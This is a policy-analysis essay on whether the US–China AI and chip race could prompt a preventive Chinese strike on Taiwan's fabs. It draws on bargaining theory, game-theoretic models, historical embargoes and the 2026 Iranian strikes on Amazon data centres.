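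Such mistakes are easy to make about AI. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellite images help show how big a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs. Sarah Kreps, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers this uncertainty the main danger and thinks that a faster, more open race might be safer. But better information can also make a state more willing to fight. Britain became more willing in 1939 as it came to understand what Hitler wanted, and China would have more reason to attack if it discovered that American laboratories were further ahead than it had thought.

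A commitment problem arises when a state can't bind itself to a deal. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. The United States has a similar difficulty with China, because it can't prove today how it would use AI it might have in 2030.

Fearon also considered whether states fight over things they can't divide, but he found this explanation weaker because states can usually trade one issue for another. Taiwan's sovereignty may be hard to divide, but chips and compute are easy to divide, so a commitment problem is the more likely obstacle to a deal about them.

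### When power shifts too fast for a deal

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) worked out when such a problem leads to war. He assumed that both sides know everything about each other, which rules out misjudgement as the cause.

In his model, two states share a stream of benefits, such as the revenue from a territory, and either can attack at any time. War settles the matter for good. The winner gets all the benefits except the share that the fighting destroys. One state is growing stronger, so it must offer the declining state at least what that state could expect from fighting now. But once the rising state is stronger, it will go back on any deal that gives it less than it could win by force. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when:

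shift in the odds of winning × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the benefits and each state now has a 50% chance of winning. The declining state can then expect 40% of the original benefits by fighting now. If its rival's chance of winning rises to 80% next year, the rival could get 64% by fighting, so it would leave the declining state at most 36%. That is less than 40%, so the declining state attacks now. If the rival's chance rises only to 70%, it can leave the declining state as much as 44%, so they can make a deal. The declining state attacks if its rival's chance will rise above 75%.

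The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose both states value each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's. If the rival's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% within a year, the rival can't keep the peace even by handing over all of that year's benefits. If the same shift takes ten years, we calculate that the rival could keep the peace by conceding about 46% of the benefits in each of those years. Neither side would have a reason to break that deal during that time.

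China resembles the declining state in Powell's model, but imperfectly. War is final in the model, whereas an attack on the fabs would interrupt the American rise for perhaps two or three years. The odds of winning a war also depend on missiles, submarines and geography, so American compute could grow 2.6-fold in a year without changing those odds by anything close to 25 percentage points.

It would be different if AI suddenly became good enough to decide wars. Powell discusses Fearon's model of bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Each concession makes the other side stronger and leads to a new demand. The states still never fight if small concessions cause only small shifts in power, but they may fight if one concession causes a large jump. In Powell's version, war always destroys a fixed share of the benefits, and the states may fight only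 if the jump is as large as in the example above, which means at least 25 percentage points if that share is a fifth.

Chips are also a source of power, which gives Thompson's remedy of selling them to China an advantage over diplomatic assurances. The United States could break a promise to treat China well, but it couldn't take back an H200 already running in a Chinese data centre. Selling chips makes the shift in power smaller and, unlike access to TSMC's production lines, doesn't depend on trust.

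Powell describes another way war can start, which is that keeping the peace becomes too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that staying ready for a Soviet nuclear attack indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider starting a war at a time of its own choosing. He never started one. Chinese leaders might similarly tire of paying to keep up in AI, but destroying TSMC's fabs wouldn't end that expense, because the United States would rebuild.

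None of these conditions makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. A model can help identify the circumstances in which China might attack, but some of what happens then will be chance.

### A simple test of whether attacking pays

For a strike on the fabs, a simpler test than Powell's is enough. China gains from attacking if:

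*r* × *D* > *c* + *w*

*D* is what China would lose if the American lead in AI became decisive, and *r* is how much the attack reduces the chance of that. The attack would also harm China, where *c* is the chips and trade it would lose when the fabs stopped, and *w* is the expected loss from retaliation, including the risk of a wider war.

Some illustrative numbers show which quantities matter in the test. Let *D* be 100 and *w* be 25, so that China expects retaliation to be a quarter as bad as lasting American dominance. Let *c* be 10 if China can buy Taiwanese chips freely and 4 under export controls. Under controls, *c* stays above zero because Chinese companies still buy phone and computer processors from TSMC.

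| Fall in the chance of a decisive American lead (*r*) | Gain from attacking | With open chip trade (cost 35) | Under export controls (cost 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 12 | Doesn't attack | Doesn't attack |
| 0.32 | 32 | Doesn't attack | Attacks |
| 0.40 | 40 | Attacks | Attacks |

The trade lost to export controls changes China's decision only if *r* is between 0.29 and 0.35. Below that range China never attacks, and above it China attacks even with open trade.

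The value of *r* is easy to overestimate because it is the difference between two probabilities. Suppose China's leaders see a 30% chance of a decisive American lead and think an attack would prevent it in 40% of those cases. Then *r* is only 0.12. For *r* to reach 0.40, they might have to see an 80% chance and expect an attack to prevent the lead in half of those cases. Because *r* can't exceed the chance of a decisive lead without an attack, leaders who put that chance below 29% wouldn't attack even if they expected an attack to eliminate it.

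Experts disagree widely about that danger. Delaney thinks the only country with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might not always succeed.

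Fearon himself doubts that *D* is very large. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he notes that North Korea has a tiny economy but is safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He argues that China's nuclear weapons would still protect it if America had AGI. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, with no chance to test the plan. The defender could respond with decoys or new ways to deliver its bombs. If Fearon is right, the worst China has to fear from American AI may be losing any hope of taking Taiwan, which would be painful but wouldn't threaten the country's survival.

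If *D* were 50, an attack would be worthwhile only if *r* exceeded 0.58 under controls or 0.70 with open trade. If *D* were below 29, no attack would ever be worthwhile. But the decision depends on what China's leaders believe *D* to be. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

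### Revenge and the option to wait

The test makes attacking look better than it is, because it assumes that an attack wouldn't change how the United States used a decisive lead. Suppose an attack cuts the chance of such a lead from 80% to 40%, but makes the United States vengeful enough to raise *D* from 100 to 125. China's expected loss then falls from 80 to 50, a gain of 30 instead of the 40 the test would give. That is too little to justify an attack under open trade and barely enough under controls.

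The test also compares attacking now with never attacking, although China could wait. Suppose its leaders don't yet know whether AI will be decisive, so they think *r* is equally likely to be 0.60 or zero. The average is 0.30, which gives an immediate attack under controls an expected net gain of 1. If they wait a year, they can find out which value is right and attack only if it is the high one. Even if waiting reduces that value to 0.50, the attack would then gain 21, so waiting has an expected net gain of 10.5.

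Waiting is therefore better in this example unless it would cut *r* roughly in half, to below 0.31. The new plants in Arizona won't cut it that much soon, since American dependence on Taiwan will hardly change before 2028. Rapid progress in AI might do so if China's leaders thought that American laboratories would have all the chips they needed in another year.

### Testing Thompson's claim

Thompson originally argued that China's trade with TSMC deters it from attacking. In the test, *c* represents that trade, and restoring it would add 6 to China's loss from an attack. This would change China's decision only within a narrow range of *r*, which shrinks as AI becomes more important. If *D* were 200, export controls would change the decision only if *r* were between 0.145 and 0.175. This is awkward for Thompson, who worries about TSMC precisely because AI might be decisive, since the deterrent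 effect of Chinese purchases from TSMC matters less the more decisive AI is.

Controls may also raise *r*, which helps his case. They slow Chinese AI and so make a decisive American lead more likely, which means an attack would remove more danger. Under controls, an attack on the fabs would also mainly hit American AI, whereas with open trade it would cut off many of China's AI chips too. Suppose *r* is 0.25 with open trade and 0.33 under controls. With open trade, China would gain 25 from an attack and lose 35. Under controls it would gain 33 and lose 29, so it would attack. The rise in *r* contributes more to this result than the loss of trade does.

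But controls could also lower *r*. A delay helps China only if it can use the time to catch up, which it would struggle to do with few chips and ageing machines. If this reduced *r* from 0.38 to 0.27, controls would prevent an attack that would have been worthwhile for China under open trade.

So Thompson's claim is right if controls frighten China more than they weaken it. His argument is stronger as a warning about fear than about trade. Tighter restrictions on chipmaking machines, which he wants, could raise or lower *r*, because they would leave China further behind but also less able to benefit from a delay.

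### Relative gains

The test assumes that China would attack only to avoid a loss of its own. Another possibility is that it would value American losses in themselves. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states care about the gap between their own gains and those of others, and he wrote a state's satisfaction as:

own payoff − *k* × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

The larger *k* is, the more the state minds being behind. A state with this attitude will accept a loss if its rival loses more than 1 + 1/*k* times as much. When *k* is 1, the rival has to lose more than twice as much, and when *k* is 0.5, more than three times as much.

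Whether China would pass this test depends on whether its leaders compare themselves with the United States on compute or on wealth. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses more output than the United States, so a government concerned with relative wealth would have another reason not to attack. The argument from relative gains therefore works only if Chinese leaders care much more about compute than about the rest of the economy.

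Powell explained in a 1991 article why states might care about relative gains even if they aren't envious. A rival's gains worry them if the rival could use those gains in a war, and worry them much less if war is too damaging to be a realistic option. The question therefore depends again on *D*. If China's nuclear weapons remain a reliable deterrent, China can tolerate the United States getting ahead.

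Duncan Snidal showed in the same year that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are more, a state that harms itself to harm one rival falls behind all the others.

### Sabotage with two rivals and with ten

Economists who study contests have reached a similar conclusion. Edward Lazear pointed out in 1989 that employees competing for a promotion can work harder or undermine their colleagues, and that a bigger prize encourages both. He used this to explain why firms often keep pay fairly equal among people who have to cooperate. Kai Konrad, writing in 2000 about lobbying, added that sabotaging one rival also helps every other contestant, so the saboteur gets only part of the benefit despite putting in all the effort.

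Suppose each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and sabotage halves one rival's effort. With two equal contestants, the saboteur's chance rises from 50% to 67%. With ten, it rises only from 10% to about 10.5%, because the other eight contestants benefit too.

The AI race is close to a contest between two countries, and a decisive advantage is about as large as a prize can be. Both facts make sabotage more tempting than in most industries. Lazear's reasoning about pay also suggests that sabotage would be less tempting if losing were less terrible.

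If we treat compute as effort, the same rule gives a rough estimate of *r*. The table uses the previous section's paths for an attack at the end of 2026 and gives compute in millions of H100 equivalents. We assume that American compute would keep growing 2.6-fold a year without an attack, and that an attack wouldn't change China's compute.

| Race decided at the end of | US compute after an attack | China's compute | China's chance of winning without an attack | China's chance of winning after an attack | *r* |
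|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 | 7 | 7% | 15% | 0.08 |
| 2029, Arizona takes over | 82 | 16 | 2% | 16% | 0.14 |
| 2029, Arizona takes over | 82 | 42 | 6% | 34% | 0.28 |
| 2029, US supply never restored | 46 | 42 | 6% | 48% | 0.42 |

Only the last row has an *r* high enough to justify an attack at the costs we have assumed. That row assumes that China doubles its compute every year after losing access to foreign machines, and that the United States restores nothing in three years. The whole table also assumes that the winner is certain to gain a decisive advantage. If the chance were 50%, every *r* would be half as large, and none would reach 0.29.

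Compute is a crude measure of a country's chances, and this rule probably overstates China's because it ignores the United States' better algorithms. But *r* would be higher if the race lasted until 2030, since the gap between what the United States would have and what it expected to have keeps growing. A Chinese leader who was very optimistic about domestic chips and expected AGI around 2030 could arrive at a number that made an attack seem worthwhile.

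### Root's game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Philip Root, which RAND published in June 2026, reaches a gloomier result. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each country does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth in Root's game. But if the two countries play only once, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own choice alone.

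The payoffs in every prisoner's dilemma have the same order. These numbers are ours, with China's payoff first:

| | The US holds back | The US sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **China sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States holds back, China gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If the United States sabotages, China gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. China therefore sabotages in both cases, as does the United States, and each gets 2.

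This result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 4, which assumes that a country gains from unprovoked sabotage. If retaliation reduces that payoff to 2.5, China's best reply to an opponent that holds back is to hold back as well. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, because neither country wants to be the only one that holds back, but mutual restraint is now one too. Each country would then need assurance about the other's intentions more than a way to win.

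Root then adds "wonder weapons" (weapons made possible by an AGI breakthrough that could upset the balance of power), repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. With the payoffs above, each country can deter the other from cheating by threatening permanent sabotage, if both value next year at least half as much as this year.

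Cooperation might fail because, as in Fearon's gunslinger example, a player who wins outright doesn't have to worry about later punishment. If both countries value next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and we ignore what each gets when the game ends, cooperation breaks down once the chance of the game ending in a given year exceeds 44%. That is a high threshold, but a government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two might think the chance was that high.

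Root's last extension includes AI dangers that grow over time, such as misuse, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous capabilities to other countries or groups. These dangers could give both governments a reason to cooperate on limiting that spread.

Others have questioned whether a prisoner's dilemma is the right starting point. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a nuclear arms race has that game's payoffs but an AI race doesn't. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a different model for RAND, in which each country chooses whether to speed up its own AI at the expense of safety. Exactly one country develops AGI, but the other still benefits because it can adopt the technology later. Both tend to race if the advantage of being first outweighs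 the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable as those perceived risks increase.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the side that comes second in the race still gains, only less than the winner, whereas in our test it loses 100. This assumption matters a great deal, because a Chinese government that shared it would have little reason to attack anybody's fabs.

A game with only two choices also treats hacking a laboratory and firing missiles at Taiwan as the same move. Covert sabotage might do the saboteur very little harm if nobody could prove who did it, so a payoff of 4 is plausible. China couldn't hide a missile attack, and retaliation would probably be severe. Root's result is therefore better evidence that the two countries will covertly sabotage each other's AI projects than that China will destroy TSMC's fabs.

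Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to dominate AI alone could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They hope this threat could keep the peace by deterring any such attempt, so that no sabotage would be needed. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This approach depends on whether the leading country can make its restraint believable.

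### Whether the United States could promise restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this problem as a game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The United States first sends a signal of restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to "trample" the rival, meaning to threaten the rival's survival. War harms both sides, but the rival prefers it to being trampled. Only an aggressive United States gains from trampling.

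Spending money just to show goodwill fails in this game. An aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one, so it would spend the same amount, wait for its advantage and then use it. A promise works only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Such a promise reassures the rival because neither kind of government would want to break it, though it doesn't reveal which kind is in power.

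Patell and Guest find that AI makes such promises hard to keep credible, for two reasons. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that is large today might mean little to a country with overwhelming power. Other governments could no longer do much to punish it, and a sum that now seems enormous might be trivial in an economy transformed by AI.

The other reason is the type shift problem, which is that intentions can change. Beijing might trust the current president but not know who will be in office when the advantage arrives, or how that much power would affect them. In the game, the rival refrains from war only if:

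chance that a restrained government turns aggressive ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of being dominated

With our figures for an attack under export controls, the right-hand side is 29 ÷ 100, or 0.29. This is the same threshold as in our test, because a preventive war in this game removes the danger completely. An attack on Taiwan's fabs would only delay it. If the attack prevented domination in 40% of cases, China would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above about 72%. An American promise wouldn't have to be very convincing to keep China's estimate below that level.

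In the game, the United States is also sure to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be much easier if China doubted this. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that, if it is, the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then try to dominate China. The combined chance is 15%, too low to justify an attack even if the attack removed the danger entirely. The promise also wouldn't have to last forever, since China might expect to catch up eventually.

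Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make restraint more believable. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over first strikes, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. They doubt any one of these would be enough, but think several together might be.

A more radical idea is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable to the United States as security for its promise. Many American AI chips could sit in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

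Taiwan's fabs already serve as a rough, unplanned form of escrow, because Chinese missiles can reach the source of America's future chips. As production moves to Arizona, China loses this leverage, which might make American promises slightly less believable. But the fabs are a poor guarantee, because by the time the United States could dominate China, it would already have its chips.

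## Checking against states that were cut off in the past

The models in the last section depend on what China's leaders believe and how much they would sacrifice, and nobody outside Beijing knows either. History provides a separate check, because several past governments faced a rival that withheld something vital, and historians know how they responded.

### Choosing the cases

Pearl Harbor, the precedent most people think of, can't show how often cutting off a state's supplies leads to war. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked in December, but people think of this case because it ended in war.

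Suppose governments imposed 100 embargoes in a century, five of which led to war, and the century had ten wars in all. Someone who studied only the wars would find an embargo behind half of them, even though just 5% of the embargoes led to war. Only the 5% figure helps with a forecast about China, because China is under an embargo and at peace.

We should therefore choose comparison cases by the state's situation, regardless of the outcome. We include any major power that a rival deliberately cut off, without declaring war, from goods that mattered to that power's future military strength. That gives four main cases: Japan in 1940 and 1941, the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, China during the Cold War, and China since 2018. For each, we can ask whether the state went to war with the rival that cut it off, and whether it attacked the rival's own supply.

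A looser reference class might include Italy, which didn't attack the countries that imposed sanctions on it in 1935. It might also include Britain and France, which invaded Egypt in 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, which carried much of their oil, and the United States during the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when some officials considered seizing oilfields in the Gulf. These cases would change the count of wars, but none would add a denial attack, because Britain, France and the United States wanted the oil to keep flowing. A stricter class of only states with nuclear weapons would exclude Japan and leave no clear case of an embargo that led to war.

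### Japan in 1940 and 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 with materials bought largely from the United States. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, a study for the US Army War College, Record (2009) traces how Washington cut off the supply. The date of the oil ban comes from JACAR's *Data commentary*, part of an official Japanese archive.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| January 1940 | Ends the 1911 commercial treaty with Japan |
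| July 1940 | Bans exports of aviation petrol, some lubricants, and certain grades of steel and scrap iron |
| September 1940 | Bans all scrap iron |
| December 1940 | Adds iron ore and steel |
| January 1941 | Adds copper, brass, bronze, zinc, nickel and potash |
| 26 July 1941 | Freezes Japanese assets, so that Japan needs permission to spend its dollars |
| 1 August 1941 | Announces a ban on oil exports to "aggressor countries" |

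The last two measures followed Japan's occupation of southern Indochina, which put its forces within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Japan imported 90% of its oil, and at least three-quarters of that came from the United States.

By Record's account, President Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing. He had predicted in October 1940 that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Indies. But officials at the State and Treasury departments, including Dean Acheson, refused every Japanese request for licences and dollars. When Roosevelt learned of this in August, he let it stand. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

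Estimates of how long Japan's oil would last varied widely. In June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported estimates of Japan's stocks ranging from 6 million to 10.8 million tons and thought the higher figure more accurate, according to *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), a post on the naval history blog Warshipsresearch. Japan used about 5.9 million tons of crude oil and petrol a year, so its stocks would have lasted between 12 and 22 months. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's planning board, said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even if civilian use was strictly rationed.

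*Japan's Decision for War*, an essay by the US Army historian Morton, covers the meetings that autumn. On 6 September the leaders agreed in the Emperor's presence to keep negotiating while completing preparations for war by the end of October. A paper for the meeting, which Record quotes, acknowledged that the war would be long and that Japan could hardly expect the United States to surrender. The hope was that early victories or a British defeat would change American opinion. Nagano argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, so it should fight.

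Later that month the army and navy chiefs asked for a decision by 15 October, because oil was running down and the best season for operations was approaching. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted more time and was willing to make concessions over China. General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, refused. Konoe resigned on 16 October, and Tojo replaced him two days later.

On 5 November the new government approved two last offers to Washington. Under the second, Japan would have withdrawn its troops from southern Indochina in return for oil and an American promise not to interfere in its dealings with China. Tojo warned that if Japan did nothing, it would "become a third-class nation after 2 or 3 years". The fleet sailed for Hawaii on 26 November with orders that still allowed for a diplomatic settlement, and a conference on 1 December formally decided on war.

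Record thinks pride and the threat of economic destruction drove the decision. Washington wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina and end its alliance with Germany, and Japan's leaders thought this meant giving up the country's standing as a great power. They also thought waiting would make things worse. Japan's navy had 70% of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

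Acheson believed that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Many Japanese leaders also expected a long war to end in disaster, but they attacked anyway. The large economic losses China would suffer in a war over Taiwan therefore don't guarantee that its leaders would hold back.

### Where oil differs from chips

Thompson's argument about China resembles this history in one important way. In both, a government fears permanent inferiority, sees its rival growing stronger and concludes that it should fight sooner. Japan's case shows that a government can reason this way.

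But Japan was trying to seize a supply for itself. Record describes Pearl Harbor as a flanking raid to support the main operation, the conquest of South-East Asia. Japan could never realistically have aimed to deny the Americans oil, since the United States produced 63% of the world's petroleum. Japanese pilots even left the American fleet's oil tanks at Pearl Harbor untouched.

China couldn't get advanced chips by conquest. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) contrast the oilfields Japan conquered with the chip industry, which depends on suppliers in so many countries that no conqueror could take it over. They conclude that China's reliance on these suppliers deters it, and that American export controls weaken the deterrent by forcing China to find replacements. Their argument gives China a good reason not to invade Taiwan for its fabs, but a weaker reason not to destroy them.

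The second difference is that Japan was using up its oil. Every month of waiting left it with less fuel for the ships it would need in a war, and eventually its navy would have been unable to fight. China's chips keep working, its total compute is growing, and its missiles don't need Nvidia processors. China could fall further behind by waiting, but it wouldn't lose the ability to strike Taiwan, so Xi doesn't face the deadline that Tojo did.

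The pressure on Japan was also much broader than the pressure on China. China has lost access to some chips and machines but still trades in almost everything else, including the oil it imports by sea. If it attacked Taiwan, it might suffer the kind of general embargo that Japan went to war to escape.

The United States told Japan what it would have to give up to get its oil back. Washington has set no comparable terms for China to get the best chips. That spares Beijing a humiliating ultimatum, but it also means no Chinese concession would reliably end the controls.

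### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

The political scientist Dale Copeland has developed a general theory from cases like Japan's. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that a dependent state stays peaceful if its leaders expect trade to continue and becomes dangerous if they expect a rival to cut it off. Trade can therefore prevent war because both sides would lose by fighting, as liberal scholars usually argue, but it can also lead to war. Realists, who emphasise power and insecurity, argue that dependence makes a state vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what it needs.

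Copeland illustrates dependence with a state whose economy produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If the state specialises and then loses the trade, its output falls to 85 because its industries no longer suit its needs. Its real dependence is therefore 25 units, the drop from 110 to 85.

We can add expectations to this example. If leaders think that trade will continue with probability *p*, then:

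expected value of peace = 85 + 25*p*

Suppose they value war at 95, after subtracting its costs. War looks better than peace if *p* is below 0.4. The state's current trade could be the same on either side of that threshold.

This changes which American policies look dangerous. China already does without Nvidia's best chips, so continuing to withhold them takes away little that Beijing expects to have. A new threat to something Chinese industry still relies on, such as the servicing of its DUV machines, could lower Beijing's expectations more.

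Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis and war among great powers between 1790 and 1991, and reported support for it in 86.7% of cases. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of the book and Copeland's response. In the most damaging criticism, Benjamin Fordham pointed out that Copeland examined only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. That leaves out long periods when great powers traded with little conflict, as Britain and the United States did after 1896. The 86.7% is therefore not the chance that a state with gloomy expectations will attack.

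Fordham also objected to Copeland's claim that domestic politics rarely matters in decisions for war. In Japan, assassinations and other pressures had helped produce a group of leaders who wouldn't compromise. Different leaders might have responded differently to the same embargo, as Konoe's resignation suggests.

Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, asked why Japan waited until after the embargo to attack if its motive was fear of a future cut-off. Copeland replied that states usually try diplomacy first, and that Japan tried three times in 1941 before it turned decisively to war in late November. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to use for forecasting, because a long delay before an attack can look much like a decision not to attack.

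Shea also noted that a country can adapt to losing trade, so output in Copeland's example would climb from 85 back towards 100. Copeland answered that the country's rivals would keep growing in the meantime. The debate about China involves the same disagreement, since China is slowly replacing foreign chips while American compute grows faster.

*Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* (Gartzke 2017) adds the problem of reverse causation. States that are likely to fight tend to restrict trade beforehand, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. If a war follows, the embargo may be a symptom of the existing hostility rather than a cause of the war. The 1941 oil embargo was both a symptom and a cause, since Washington imposed it because Japan was expanding, and it then hastened Japan's next expansion. Gartzke also argues that if leaders' forecasts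 determine whether they fight, Copeland's theory needs to explain where those forecasts come from, and Copeland says little about this.

### The Soviet bloc under CoCom

The embargo against the Soviet bloc is the longest technology embargo between great powers. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries. The lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and many civilian goods with military uses, including advanced computers and machines for making chips. CoCom lasted until 1994, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

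The Soviet Union responded by stealing, copying and smuggling. In the late 1960s it decided to base a family of computers on IBM's System/360. The KGB had a branch for collecting Western technology, which Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet officer, exposed to French intelligence in the early 1980s. Around the same time, a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines that could make quieter submarine propellers.

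Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that falling behind in computing would make them lose a future war. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, warned publicly that precise conventional weapons built on new electronics were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. This is probably the closest historical parallel to the fear that Thompson attributes to China. The leadership removed Ogarkov from his post that September, and Mikhail Gorbachev later chose economic reform and arms control.

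The Soviet case is only partly reassuring. The chip factories that Moscow might have wanted to destroy were in the United States, Japan and western Europe, so attacking them would have meant attacking a nuclear power or its treaty allies. The Soviet Union's restraint could reflect that danger more than any reluctance to attack a rival's technology. Taiwan, by contrast, is close to China and has no defence treaty with the United States.

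### China under two embargoes

China has lived through a much broader embargo than the present one. The United States banned almost all trade with it in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and relaxed the ban only in 1971. For part of that time, American allies also kept stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union.

China turned to the Soviet Union, which supplied factories, designs and thousands of advisers. When the Soviets withdrew their advisers in 1960, China lost its main source of advanced technology for the second time in ten years. It bought what it could from Japan and western Europe, relied on its own engineers for the rest, and tested an atomic bomb in 1964.

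China fought several conflicts in these years, but none was an attempt to destroy technology that it couldn't have. It fought the United States in Korea, India in 1962 and Soviet troops on its northern border in 1969, and it shelled islands held by Taiwan. These conflicts were over territory and security, and the fighting in Korea began before the embargo.

Since 2018, when the United States began restricting sales to individual Chinese technology companies, China has again responded without force. It has restricted purchases from the American memory maker Micron, obstructed mergers involving American chip companies and required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, according to the New Lines Institute. In 2025 it extended its controls on rare earths to some trade outside China. Pham and Scholten note that self-sufficiency in advanced chips and AI is central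 to its latest five-year plan. Chinese companies have also smuggled chips and rented them abroad.

This case isn't over, so counting it as peaceful is provisional. The threat analysts worry about also depends on AI becoming much more powerful than it was for most of these eight years.

| Cut-off state | What its rival withheld | Main response | War with that rival | Denial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
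| Japan, 1940–41 | Oil, metals and most other trade | Seized South-East Asia | Yes | No |
| Soviet bloc, 1950–91 | Computers, machine tools and other military technology | Stole, copied and smuggled | No | No |
| China, 1950–71 | Nearly all American trade and many Western goods | Took Soviet help, then relied on itself | In Korea, before the embargo | No |
| China, since 2018 | Advanced chips and the machines to make them | Builds its own, smuggles, restricts minerals | Not so far | Not so far |

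### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks on American data centres in 2026, which might look like the first denial attacks on compute, came when war was already under way. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

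On 1 March drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are meant to fail independently. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline, and cites the Uptime Institute's judgement that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports outages at banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region.

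Iran later struck Amazon in Bahrain again, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure there. Neither Amazon nor the two governments had responded to the claim when Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported it. The July strike seems to have had no effect on AWS's services, because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere, according to Morales' *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

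In the spring, AWS forecast that repairs would take months. But on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, it said that it couldn't restore one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers who had kept data only in the affected places lost it permanently.

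Iran gave several reasons for the attacks. The one closest to denial came after the first strikes, when its Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This reason had some basis. Kahn notes that the US military ran some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks. It is not known whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

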